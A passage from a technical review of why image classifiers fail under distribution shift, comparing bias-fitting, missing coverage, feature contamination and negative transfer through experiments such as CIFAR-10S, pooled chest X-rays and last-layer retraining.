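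*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a contrasting result for a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, a rule that no linear classifier can represent, and a linear spurious feature also correlates with the label. The spurious feature competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. If the same happens in image classifiers, it would limit remedies that retrain only the last layer, because these need the rest of the network to have learned the core feature.

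## Failures caused by features unrelated to the label

Geometric skew, statistical skew and simplicity bias explain why a classifier uses a feature that predicts the label in training. Classifiers can also fail when the only change is in a feature with no apparent relation to the label.

### A brighter line

Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line through the middle of every CIFAR-10 image, in the last colour channel only, and trained a ResNet on the altered images. The line did not depend on the class, so it could not help the network choose a label. When they made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might, accuracy fell by at least about 27 percentage points.

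A control experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues counts against the explanation that the network failed because no training image had such a bright line. They removed the photograph from the last channel, leaving only the line there, and kept the photograph in the other two channels. Bright lines were just as new to a network trained on these images, but they did not affect its accuracy.

In the original version, the last channel contained both the line and a faint copy of the photograph. The copy helps to predict the label, so the network uses that channel, and the line then disturbs whatever the network computes from it. Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that receives two numbers. The first is the label y itself, +1 or −1. The second is y + s, where s represents the line and is either 0.5 or −0.5 in training. The maximum-margin classifier gives these numbers weights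 of 0.8 and 0.4:

$$h=0.8\,y+0.4\,(y+s)=1.2\,y+0.4\,s$$

In training, s changes the score by only 0.2, which never changes the predicted label. If s rises above 3, every image with the label −1 gets a positive score and is misclassified. If the second number were s alone, the classifier would give it no weight.

The line never predicts the label, so it is not itself a spurious feature. But Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the sum y + s behaves like one, because it has the right sign for every training image and can have the wrong sign for test images. The network also performed better on images with bright lines when half of its training images had a horizontal line instead of a vertical one. Limited variety in the training images therefore contributed to the failure, but the control suggests that it did harm only because the line and the photograph shared a channel.

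### Tinted cats and dogs

In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs. They kept one channel of each photograph and put 95% of its brightness into blue and 5% into green, which made the image bluish, or the reverse, which made it greenish. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish, and the tint did not depend on the animal. When all the test images were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

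Nagarajan and colleagues trace this failure to a correlation that is not visible in the images, rather than simply to a shortage of greenish ones. The sum of the two channels is x whatever the tint, so a classifier that used only the sum would be unaffected. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9x in a bluish image and −0.9x in a greenish one. If a certain pattern in the difference indicates a cat in a bluish image, the same cat in a greenish image produces the negative of that pattern, which can look like evidence for a dog. The difference therefore predicts the animal in 99.9% of the training images but is misleading in all the test images. With so few greenish images in training, geometric skew favours using it.

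The formal measures of Ye and colleagues classify the change between training and test images as diversity shift or correlation shift, depending on which feature the researcher considers. For tint, correlation shift is 0 because neither tint goes with a particular animal, and diversity shift is about 0.5 because bluish images make up 99.9% of the training set and none of the test set. For a hidden feature that agrees with the label in 99.9% of training images and in no test images, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.999.

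A similar experiment with handwritten digits helps to separate the effect of the hidden correlation from that of missing data. When the training digits were mostly in the first of two channels, the network was less accurate on test digits that were entirely in the second. When the training digits were equally bright in both channels, the difference in brightness was always zero, so it carried no information, and the network was robust to the same shift. Neither network had seen a digit in the second channel alone, so the comparison favours the hidden correlation as the explanation. It isn't perfectly fair, though, because the equally bright training digits were also closer to the test images.

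On this evidence, the tinted photographs are a case of bias-fitting in which the spurious feature is hard to notice. Missing coverage is also part of the explanation, because adding green images weakens the hidden correlation and increases coverage of green.

### How a network mixes in the background

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present a theory in which the network mixes an unrelated feature with the core features while learning to use the core features. The resulting failure requires neither a correlation between the unrelated feature and the label nor images in which the features are already mixed.

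They represent each image x as a sum of features:

$$x=\sum_{j\in\mathrm{core}}y\,z_j\,m_j+\sum_{j\in\mathrm{background}}z_j\,m_j$$

Each feature has a direction m_j in image space, perpendicular to the others, and a strength z_j. In training, the strengths vary independently between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the label y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, while background features do not depend on the label. In the test, the core features behave as before, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

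The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of m units:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$$

Training adjusts the weights w_k and leaves each a_k fixed at 1/m or −1/m. A unit with a positive a_k raises the score for "cow", so it is a cow unit, and the others are camel units. The loss is the hinge loss, max(1 − y·h(x), 0).

An image affects a unit's weights only if the unit is active (w_k·x > 0) and the image's margin is below 1. For a cow unit, gradient descent then adds a small multiple of x to the weights if the image shows a cow and subtracts a small multiple of x if it shows a camel. The core part of x has opposite signs in cow and camel images, so both updates strengthen the same core weights. The background part has the same sign in both, so the camel updates cancel the cow updates to the background weights.

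This cancellation requires the unit to be active equally often on cows and camels, but training soon ends that balance. Zhang and colleagues prove that a substantial share of the units become active on nearly all images of one class and almost none of the other. A unit active on cows then keeps adding the backgrounds of cow pictures, because it is active on hardly any of the camel pictures that would cancel them.

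Suppose a cow unit is active on 90% of cows and 10% of camels, the classes are equally common, and every feature has an average strength of 0.5. If the unit's activity does not depend on the individual strengths, the average update to a core weight is proportional to ½(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.25. The average update to a background weight is proportional to ½(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.20, so the unit learns the background 80% as fast as the core feature.

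A linear network has no ReLU to make units inactive, so every unit responds to every image, and the background contributions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights of such a network stay close to zero.

### When the background moves

For example, a cow unit might have weights of 1 on shape and 0.8 on background, and a camel unit might have weights of −1 and 0.8. A cow with shape and background strengths of 0.5 gives the cow unit an output of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The camel unit receives −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so it stays inactive. If the background strength changes to −0.5, the cow unit's output falls to 0.1. At that background strength, a less distinct cow with a shape strength of 0.3 activates neither unit.

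In this example the network loses its evidence for "cow" but never gains evidence for "camel". The general theorem also doesn't show that the network mislabels images, because it concerns the loss and not the share of wrong labels. The loss approaches zero on training data and stays substantial after the shift, but an output of zero already gives a hinge loss of 1, so the loss can be substantial without the network favouring the wrong class. With many classes, or units of unequal strength, such a weak signal could easily lead to errors. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) similarly finds that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data.

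Zhang and colleagues confirmed the difference between ReLU and linear networks in simulations with 32 core and 32 background features. The ReLU network learned both kinds of features and failed after the shift, while the linear network generalized. Background features also accumulated with three other activation functions and with a different optimizer.

Memorization does not explain this, because the theory draws new examples for every training step. *How Spurious Features are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) analyses the separate problem of models memorizing unrelated features of their training examples. Contamination also differs from competition between features. In the model studied in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a number of examples that is normally enough to learn the core rule is not enough when a correlated feature is present. A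 contaminated network does learn the core features, but it can't use them independently of the background.

Missing data still contributes to the failure. The test backgrounds lie outside the training range, which makes this a diversity shift. If the training backgrounds had varied evenly around zero, their contributions to the weights would largely have averaged out, so broader coverage would probably have prevented the failure. But the linear network was trained on the same limited range of backgrounds and generalized anyway. In this model, the failure requires both the gap in the data and a learner that mixes the features.

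### Copying a network that generalizes well

To test whether something similar happens with photographs, Zhang and colleagues used a teacher network, usually a version of CLIP, whose internal representations of images work well across domains. They trained a student network with the same architecture and random initial weights to reproduce the teacher's representations of the images in an ordinary training set. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested both classifiers in familiar and new domains.

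| Teacher and dataset | Teacher, familiar | Student, familiar | Teacher, new | Student, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Camelyon17 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 87.0% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 64.8% |
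| ImageNet ResNet-50, iWildCam (F1 score) | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

The ImageNet scores in new domains are averages over five test sets, which include sketches and other unusual pictures. The students did better on these sets than ordinary classifiers of similar accuracy, but closed only about half of the gap to their teachers. Zhang and colleagues say that the copying succeeded because students matched their teachers on familiar images. That is true of the CLIP ResNets on ImageNet and of Camelyon17, but in the other three rows the student was already clearly worse in the familiar domain.

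The student can rely on spurious correlations that the teacher doesn't use, because it has to learn its own way of producing the teacher's representations from pixels. If most cows in its training images stand on grass, it can use grass to predict the teacher's representation of a cow, even if the teacher uses shape. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, since any that affect the teacher's representations should affect the student's similarly, but this doesn't rule out correlations that only the student uses.

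Gaps in the students' training data are an equally plausible explanation. CLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied collection of images than its ImageNet students, which were trained only on ImageNet's training images. Nothing in the students' training determined how they should represent a sketch. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP remains robust even without pretraining images that resemble the test sets, but this evidence concerns the teacher's data, not the student's. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) reports larger gains in robustness when the student has a larger training set, and suggests making that set more diverse. The copying experiment therefore shows that good targets are not enough, but it does not show that contamination is the reason.

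More direct evidence is that the students' internal units respond more selectively to particular classes than units in randomly initialized networks do. This selectivity drops on images from new domains, as the theory would predict. However, some units in the random networks also favoured certain classes, in the later layers of the ResNet and throughout the vision transformer (ViT), so uneven activity alone does not indicate contamination.

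### Separating contamination from the other two causes

Pictures of a background without the object can also help distinguish contamination from a spurious correlation. In the two-unit example, a background with no animal activates the cow and camel units equally, so the scores cancel. A classifier that treated grass as a sign of "cow" would still favour "cow". Contamination should therefore weaken correct answers without pushing errors towards the label that usually accompanies the background. However, as the tinted photographs show, a feature can look unrelated to the label and still be correlated with it.

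It is harder to tell whether contamination or missing coverage caused a failure, because adding images with new backgrounds should help in either case. A better test leaves the gap in the training data and changes how the model combines features. Zhang and colleagues do this by comparing ReLU and linear networks on simulated data. Linear classifiers are too weak for most photographs, so tests on real images need a different control.

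The control in the brighter-line experiment nearly tests the contamination theory, and its result is some evidence against it. The line had its own channel and no relation to the label, and the classifier was a nonlinear ResNet. Contamination should therefore have been possible, but brightening the line did no harm. Perhaps one line is too small a feature, since the theory assumes many background features that together have a strong influence. Repeating the test with a larger feature would help. Zhang and colleagues added a red border to CIFAR-10 images of every class and found more colour differences in the features of a ResNet trained on them. But they compared pictures of those features and did not measure accuracy after changing the border.

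Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting training to directions that contain only core features, but nobody has a general way to find those directions without already knowing the core features. They cite *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023), which describes another kind of failure, where images from a new domain lie in directions to which the learned features do not respond. The network then misses information in the images, whereas contamination makes it respond to something it should ignore.

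### Does varied training data keep features apart?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse images makes features unrelated to the label linear rather than removing them. A network would then represent style and subject as separate parts that add together, so a final linear layer could use the subject and ignore the style.

The evidence comes from PACS, with sketches as the new domain. CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 85.7% accuracy on the sketches, compared with 76.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. CLIP's representations clearly retained style, because a linear classifier using them misidentified the domain of only 0.19% of images. But the corresponding error for the ERM network was only 1.02%, so the separability of the domains alone can hardly explain the nine-point difference in accuracy.

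Later work gives the conjecture better support. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained networks from scratch on controlled images and tested them on new combinations of familiar properties. Performance improved with a wider range of properties and combinations in the training data, but not with more images of the same kind. The networks learned spurious features when diversity was low, useful features that they combined nonlinearly when it was moderate, and representations in which the properties added together only when it was high. The study also proves that, with such additive representations, two combinations for each value of a property are enough to generalize perfectly to all the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that such a structure is also necessary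 for this kind of generalization.

These results don't test contamination itself, because they concern new combinations of properties the network has already seen rather than backgrounds outside the training range. They do suggest that coverage can matter in ways not measured by the number of training images from the target domain. Varied training images may change how a network represents all its features, and so make it more robust even in domains absent from those images.

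## Experiments in which training on target-domain images lowers accuracy

If varied training images can make a classifier more robust even in domains it has never seen, images from the target domain should help more. The under-coverage explanation implies that they will. Under the bias-fitting explanation, they can lower accuracy if they introduce a label correlation, as with the extra pictures of camels on beaches.

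Adding target-domain images that carry a spurious correlation to the training set is the best available way to distinguish bias-fitting from missing data. If target-domain accuracy falls, that is strong evidence against missing data as the explanation. A rise is less informative, because the benefit of better coverage may have outweighed the harm from the correlation.

### Colour and grayscale photographs

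Wang, Qinami and colleagues ran such a test in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), using CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. They converted 5% of the photographs to grayscale in five classes and 95% in the other five. The resulting set, CIFAR-10S, has 25,000 colour images and 25,000 grayscale ones, so neither domain is rare, but 95% of the colour images belong to the first five classes. They tested on colour and grayscale copies of the usual test set, in which all ten classes are equally common.

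They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10S from random initial weights, and compared it with networks trained entirely on grayscale or entirely on colour images.

| Training set | Colour images in training | Accuracy on colour test images |
|---|---|---|
| All grayscale | 0 | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10S | 25,000 | 89.0% |
| All colour | 50,000 | 95.1% |

The network trained on CIFAR-10S, which includes 25,000 colour images, misclassified 11% of colour test images, while the network trained only on grayscale images misclassified 7%. The uncertainty is about 0.5 percentage points for the CIFAR-10S network and 0.2 for the grayscale one, so chance does not explain the gap.

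By the measures of Ye and colleagues, the all-grayscale set has a diversity shift of 1, the maximum, and a correlation shift of 0 relative to the colour test set. CIFAR-10S has a diversity shift of only 0.25 but a correlation shift of 0.32. The network was more accurate under the largest possible diversity shift than under a moderate correlation shift.

The errors also went in the direction that bias-fitting predicts. On colour test images, the network trained on CIFAR-10S favoured the five classes that had been mostly in colour during training. In that training set, a colour image is 19 times as likely to come from a mostly colour class as from a mostly grayscale one (4,750 images against 250). Suppose that, judging by shape alone, a colour test image is 4 times as likely to belong to a mostly grayscale class as to a mostly colour one. A classifier that combines both clues gives odds of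 19 to 4 for the mostly colour class, a probability of 83%. But colour is unrelated to class in the test set, so the mostly grayscale class is actually more likely, with a probability of 80%. A clear shape would still outweigh the colour, which may be why accuracy fell by only a few points.

### Why this is not a shortage of colour images

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) defines a spurious correlation as the result of under-representing some group of samples within a class. This is the critic's view that bias-fitting is just a kind of missing data. On this view, the problem in CIFAR-10S is that five classes have too few colour images, with 250 each.

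The all-grayscale set has no colour images of any class, yet it produced the better classifier for colour photographs. If a shortage of colour images had caused the errors, removing the last 250 should have increased them.

The relative shortage of colour images, 250 compared with 4,750 in each of the other classes, is itself the correlation between colour and class, as in Idrissi and colleagues' balancing experiments. The critic can still call it a shortage, but removing the colour from every image corrects it as well as adding colour images would.

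Discarding the colour from CIFAR-10S produces the all-grayscale set, so CIFAR-10S contained everything needed to train a ResNet-18 to 93.0% accuracy on colour photographs. Standard training on CIFAR-10S still reached only 89.0%. Like the copying experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, this comparison changes the correlation without removing any objects from the training data.

The critic's view remains strong where a combination is absent or nearly absent from the training data, as in Jeon and colleagues' smallest training sets, which have only a handful of counterexamples. Adding colour images of the five mostly grayscale classes would also be a sensible remedy for CIFAR-10S, because it would weaken the correlation between colour and class.

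The result is also narrow because removing colour is a mild shift. On colour images, the all-grayscale network was only 2.1 points behind the all-colour one. Better coverage of colour could therefore raise accuracy only slightly, and even a modest harm could outweigh that gain. A classifier trained only on photographs could gain much more from sketches or from a varied web-scale collection, and might well improve even if those images carried a strong label correlation.

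Wang and colleagues also tried larger shifts. Instead of converting images to grayscale, they reduced the resolution to a quarter or used ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Standard training averaged 73.7% accuracy over the two domains with reduced resolution and 79.4% with ImageNet pictures. But these tests did not include a network trained on one domain alone, so they do not show whether the second domain's images lowered accuracy.

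### Remedies on the same images

If the training images already contain the necessary information, using them differently should recover some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10S, all of which require labels showing which training images are in colour.

| Method | Colour | Grayscale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
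| Oversampling | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, uniform confusion | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial training, gradient reversal | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Joint labels with correction | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent training | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

Oversampling, which shows the network the rare combinations more often during training, hardly helped, perhaps because the network fitted all its training images with or without it. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, reweighting also lost its benefit when the network fitted all its training images. Without random cropping and flipping, the oversampled network overfitted badly and reached only 79.2% accuracy.

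Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the domain from the network's features. A second classifier is trained to identify the domain from those features, and the main network is trained to make it fail. The method did hide much of the colour information, since a simple classifier could identify the domain from the features 99.0% of the time before and 78.2% after. But it also blurred the differences between classes. Wang and colleagues found that features from a network trained only on colour images distinguish colour from grayscale with 82% accuracy, although nothing in the training encouraged the network to learn the difference. Features that are useful for recognizing objects evidently carry some information about colour, so suppressing it also makes classes harder to distinguish.

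The joint-label network chooses among 20 labels, one for each combination of class y and domain d. Wang and colleagues then divide each probability by the share of training images with that combination:

$$P_{\mathrm{test}}(y,d\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\mathrm{train}}(y,d\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{train}}(y,d)}$$

For a colour image, the divisor is 0.095 for a mostly colour class and 0.005 for a mostly grayscale one. In the earlier example, this changes the odds from 19 to 4 for the wrong class to 4 to 1 for the right one. The correction raised the network's accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%. The images and weights were the same in both cases, so better coverage can't explain the gain. The correction assumes that class and colour are unrelated in the test set, which a user would have to know.

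Domain-independent training puts two final classifiers on a shared network, one trained on the colour images and one on the grayscale images, and adds their scores for each test image. The colour classifier favours the classes with mostly colour images and the grayscale classifier favours the others, so these preferences should largely cancel. Summing the scores gave 92.0% accuracy, compared with 88.9% when using only the classifier for the image's own domain. Even so, the method was slightly less accurate on colour images than the all-grayscale network, and much less accurate than the all-colour network, which reached 95.1%.

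No remedy was best in every experiment. When the second domain was ImageNet pictures, oversampling did slightly worse than standard training (78.6% against 79.4%), because five of the classes had so few ImageNet pictures that the network overfitted them. On the face photographs of CelebA, oversampling did best, and domain-independent training helped mainly with attributes strongly correlated with sex, such as baldness.

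### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Whereas Wang and colleagues created their correlation on purpose, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied one that arises whenever researchers pool images from hospitals with different rates of disease. They used four public chest X-ray collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or "no finding". For each label and each of the twelve ordered pairs of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on the images from both, then tested each network on both hospitals. This gave 108 settings.

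Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one of these collections and 1.3% in another, so knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict its label in the pooled set. Training tends to calibrate predictions to each group's disease rate, as Kina and Petersen argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the diseased and healthy images from each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). When they cut the combined training set to the size of the single-hospital set, accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

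These percentages are limited evidence for bias-fitting. If the second hospital's images made no difference, accuracy would still fall by chance in about half of the settings, and Compton and colleagues trained each network only three times. Accuracy rose in most settings, and in 49% even when the number of images was held equal, so the second hospital's images often contributed something besides their number. Better evidence for bias-fitting comes from which images the networks misclassified.

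Suppose a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. A classifier that used only the hospital would call every image from A diseased and every image from B healthy. It would be right on the diseased images from A and the healthy images from B, which Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group, and wrong on the rest, the leftover group. A network that learns more about the disease should not lose accuracy on either group, whereas one that relies more on the hospital should gain accuracy on the shortcut group and lose it on the leftover group. The second pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

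Looking only at those 47 settings makes a loss in the leftover group more likely, because the leftover group contained the worst group in 92 of all 108 settings. The pattern is still persuasive because the shortcut group improved at the same time, which doesn't follow from selecting those settings.

The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a hospital to the training data nearly always helped with an enlarged heart but rarely with pneumonia, although the rates of both differ a lot between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a clue. The networks could detect the hospital. A simple classifier using their internal features told hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from training, but separated diseased from healthy images only 70–80% of the time.

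For most diseases, worst-group accuracy fell more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. This is consistent with the networks relying on the hospital to make diagnoses. But adding many healthy images also makes the disease rarer in the training set as a whole, so a network may diagnose it less often at both hospitals without distinguishing between them. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, which suggests that the networks already missed most cases. Diagnosing less often would not naturally produce the shortcut pattern, since each of the two groups contains both diseased and healthy images, but it could explain part of the decline.

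### What balancing does

Compton and colleagues removed the correlation between hospital and disease by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This raised worst-group accuracy, compared with pooling all the images, in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm. Training on the balanced data from both hospitals beat training on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those 45 settings.

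Balancing can lower accuracy because it discards images. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where ordinary pooling had helped, and in 27% of all settings. When the balanced and unbalanced sets were the same size, it did so in only 16% of cases, so part of the harm from balancing comes from lost coverage.

Balancing can also fail because it makes hospital and disease independent in the dataset as a whole but not necessarily among images that look alike. For example, either the disease or hospital A's scanner might cause a faint shadow. Among images with this shadow, those from hospital B are more likely to show disease, even if both hospitals have the same disease rate. If a network cannot reliably identify the hospital, its predictions may then still depend on the mix of hospitals in training. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind. They note that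 balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the network's features identified the hospital least reliably (93%, against 99% for other labels).

Discarding healthy images also makes disease more common in the training set. Balancing may therefore have helped either because the networks had relied on the hospital or because they had diagnosed disease too rarely. An earlier experiment by Zech and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied the rate at each hospital from set to set. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia.

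| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When the rates differed, its score rose on the pooled test images and fell in Indiana. The number of images and the overall pneumonia rate stayed the same, so the natural explanation for the gains on the pooled images is that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. The losses in Indiana are less certain, because the Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia images and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

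One result in the same study favours pooling. A network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images, with their very different natural rates, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for one trained on the NIH alone. These ranges overlap too, but there is no sign that the correlation outweighed the benefit of more images. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images taken separately. Much of the pooled score must have come from telling the hospitals apart, since ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861.

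### When data sources conflict

Added data can lower accuracy even when it doesn't introduce a shortcut. The best rule for one hospital may be slightly wrong for another, and a model trained on both may learn a compromise that works well for neither. Researchers call this negative transfer, and it is a third explanation, distinct from bias-fitting and under-coverage.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off using intensive-care records from twelve hospitals instead of images. They trained models to predict death, using 1,500 patients per hospital, and tested them on new patients from the original hospital. Adding a particular hospital's records to the training set raised the AUC by 0.08 for one original hospital and lowered it by 0.01 for another.

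Their explanation is that more data reduces error, but data from another source can make the training set less like the test set. In a simple version, the combined set's distance from the test set is the average of the two sources' distances, weighted by size. If a researcher adds 4,500 records with a distance of 0.5 to 1,500 records with a distance of 0.1, the average distance rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Real distance measures do not combine this simply, but the example shows how a larger dataset can match the test set less closely.

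Shen and colleagues estimated the distance between two hospitals' data by training a classifier to tell their records apart. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A neural network tested on another hospital improved slightly even with the least similar data, possibly because a more flexible model can fit differing data with less compromise. Similarity predicted the change in accuracy from one hospital to another only weakly, with a correlation of −0.30, and including the patients' outcomes in the measure made no difference. These results therefore do not particularly support a label correlation as the cause.

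*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a similar decline in breast images. Networks trained on one dataset did best, adding an outside dataset lowered performance, and adding two lowered it further. The outside data contained many abnormal images, so the source could have served as a clue to the label. At a fixed threshold, the share of cancers detected fell from about 66% to 53–55%, which would be expected if the networks had learned to associate the original source with health. However, performance also stayed below the original level on mixed test sets that included abnormal images from outside, where a network that exploited the source should have done well, as Zech and colleagues' pooled network did. The study attributes the decline mainly to domain shift and negative transfer, and the results on the mixed test sets support that explanation.

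### Generated images for missing combinations

Balancing removes a correlation but reduces coverage. Generated images could remove the correlation and improve coverage by supplying the combinations of label and spurious feature that the training set lacks.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automated this. One model lists the visible attributes of every training image, and a statistical test picks the attribute most informative about each class. An image-editing model then makes two edited versions of each picture. In a set of faces where the young people are women and the old people are men, it turns a young woman into a young man in one version and an old woman in the other. A classifier then trains on the original and edited pictures.

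The hardest test used training sets in which the spurious feature always agreed with the label. The table shows accuracy on real test images, separately for those where the feature and label disagree and those where they agree.

| Dataset (label, spurious feature) | Disagree: originals only | Disagree: with edits | Agree: originals only | Agree: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digit, colour) | 0.6% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
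| BFFHQ (age, sex) | 38.0% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Dogs & Cats (species, fur colour) | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 21.7% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.5% |

Both explanations predict these large gains, because every edited picture weakens the correlation and also fills a gap in coverage. The case for missing data is strongest here, since the original sets contain no exceptions to the spurious rule. Seo and colleagues also cut the enlarged sets back to their original size and kept most of the improvement. On BFFHQ, average accuracy over both kinds of test image was 80.3% for the reduced set, 80.7% for the full enlarged set and 68.6% for the original. The number of images therefore mattered little, but the reduced sets still contained the new combinations.

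Adding images to fill gaps in the training data does not always raise accuracy. When Seo and colleagues generated new pictures from captions instead of editing the originals, average accuracy on BFFHQ fell to 62.0%, lower than with no added images. On the other three datasets, generated pictures helped, but much less than edited ones. Generated pictures often differ from the originals in pose or camera angle, so they may be the wrong kind of image to fill the gaps.

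Generated pictures may also introduce a new spurious correlation. Qraitem and colleagues point out that adding them leaves the real pictures unchanged, so background still predicts the label among those. If most generated pictures of water show land birds and most real ones show water birds, a network that can tell generated pictures from real ones can use a different background rule for each, and no set of added pictures can prevent this entirely.

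Their own method therefore trains first on balanced generated pictures and then on real ones. On a dataset of dog and bird pictures, worst-group accuracy was 30.6% with real pictures alone, 59.5% with generated pictures added to balance the groups in a single training stage, and 72.6% with two stages. The one-stage and two-stage methods used the same number of generated pictures, so the 13-point difference between them is hard to attribute to coverage.

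A similar problem may limit the benefit of edited images. For each original image that follows the spurious correlation, Seo and colleagues' method adds two that break it, if every edit succeeds. In a dataset with two labels, the spurious feature then disagrees with the label in two out of three images. A network that treated all the images alike should therefore do at least as well on test images where feature and label disagree as on those where they agree. On BFFHQ, the trained network correctly classified 62.5% of the images where they disagree and 98.9% of those where they agree. Either many edits were imperfect, or the network still relied on the spurious feature for images that looked unedited.

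A control experiment by Qraitem and colleagues comes closer to separating coverage from correlation. Before training on real face photographs, they trained one network on generated faces with the same correlation between sex and smiling as the real ones, and another on generated faces without it. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with no generated faces, 69.6% with the correlated ones and 82.3% with the balanced ones. The correlated faces raised accuracy by 10.7 points despite keeping the correlation, which favours coverage or a more general benefit of extra training as the explanation. Balancing the generated faces added another 12.7 points, but it both removed their correlation and supplied more examples of the rare combinations.

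## Changing how the model learns from the same data

Researchers can also change how a network learns without changing its training images, as domain-independent training did on CIFAR-10S. If this fixes the failure, it is evidence that missing data was not the whole cause. The evidence is weaker if the new procedure uses something from outside the training set, such as a pretrained network or extra labelled images, as most procedures do.

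### Retraining the last layer

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds them up to get a score for each label. If the classifier mislabels a water bird on land, its features may contain too little information about the bird, or the last layer may give the background too much weight.

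Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these two possibilities as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the usual training set, including its spurious correlation.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common, and compute their features.
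4. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

On Waterbirds, where step 4 used about 500 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy with the groups in their training proportions fell by about four points on each dataset, presumably because the new last layer relies less on a clue that usually works in that mix.

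In another test, they trained a network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and, without refitting it, tested it on pictures whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. For a network trained without any minority images, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks could recognize the birds, but the original backgrounds were overriding what they had learned.

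### Is the balanced set new information?

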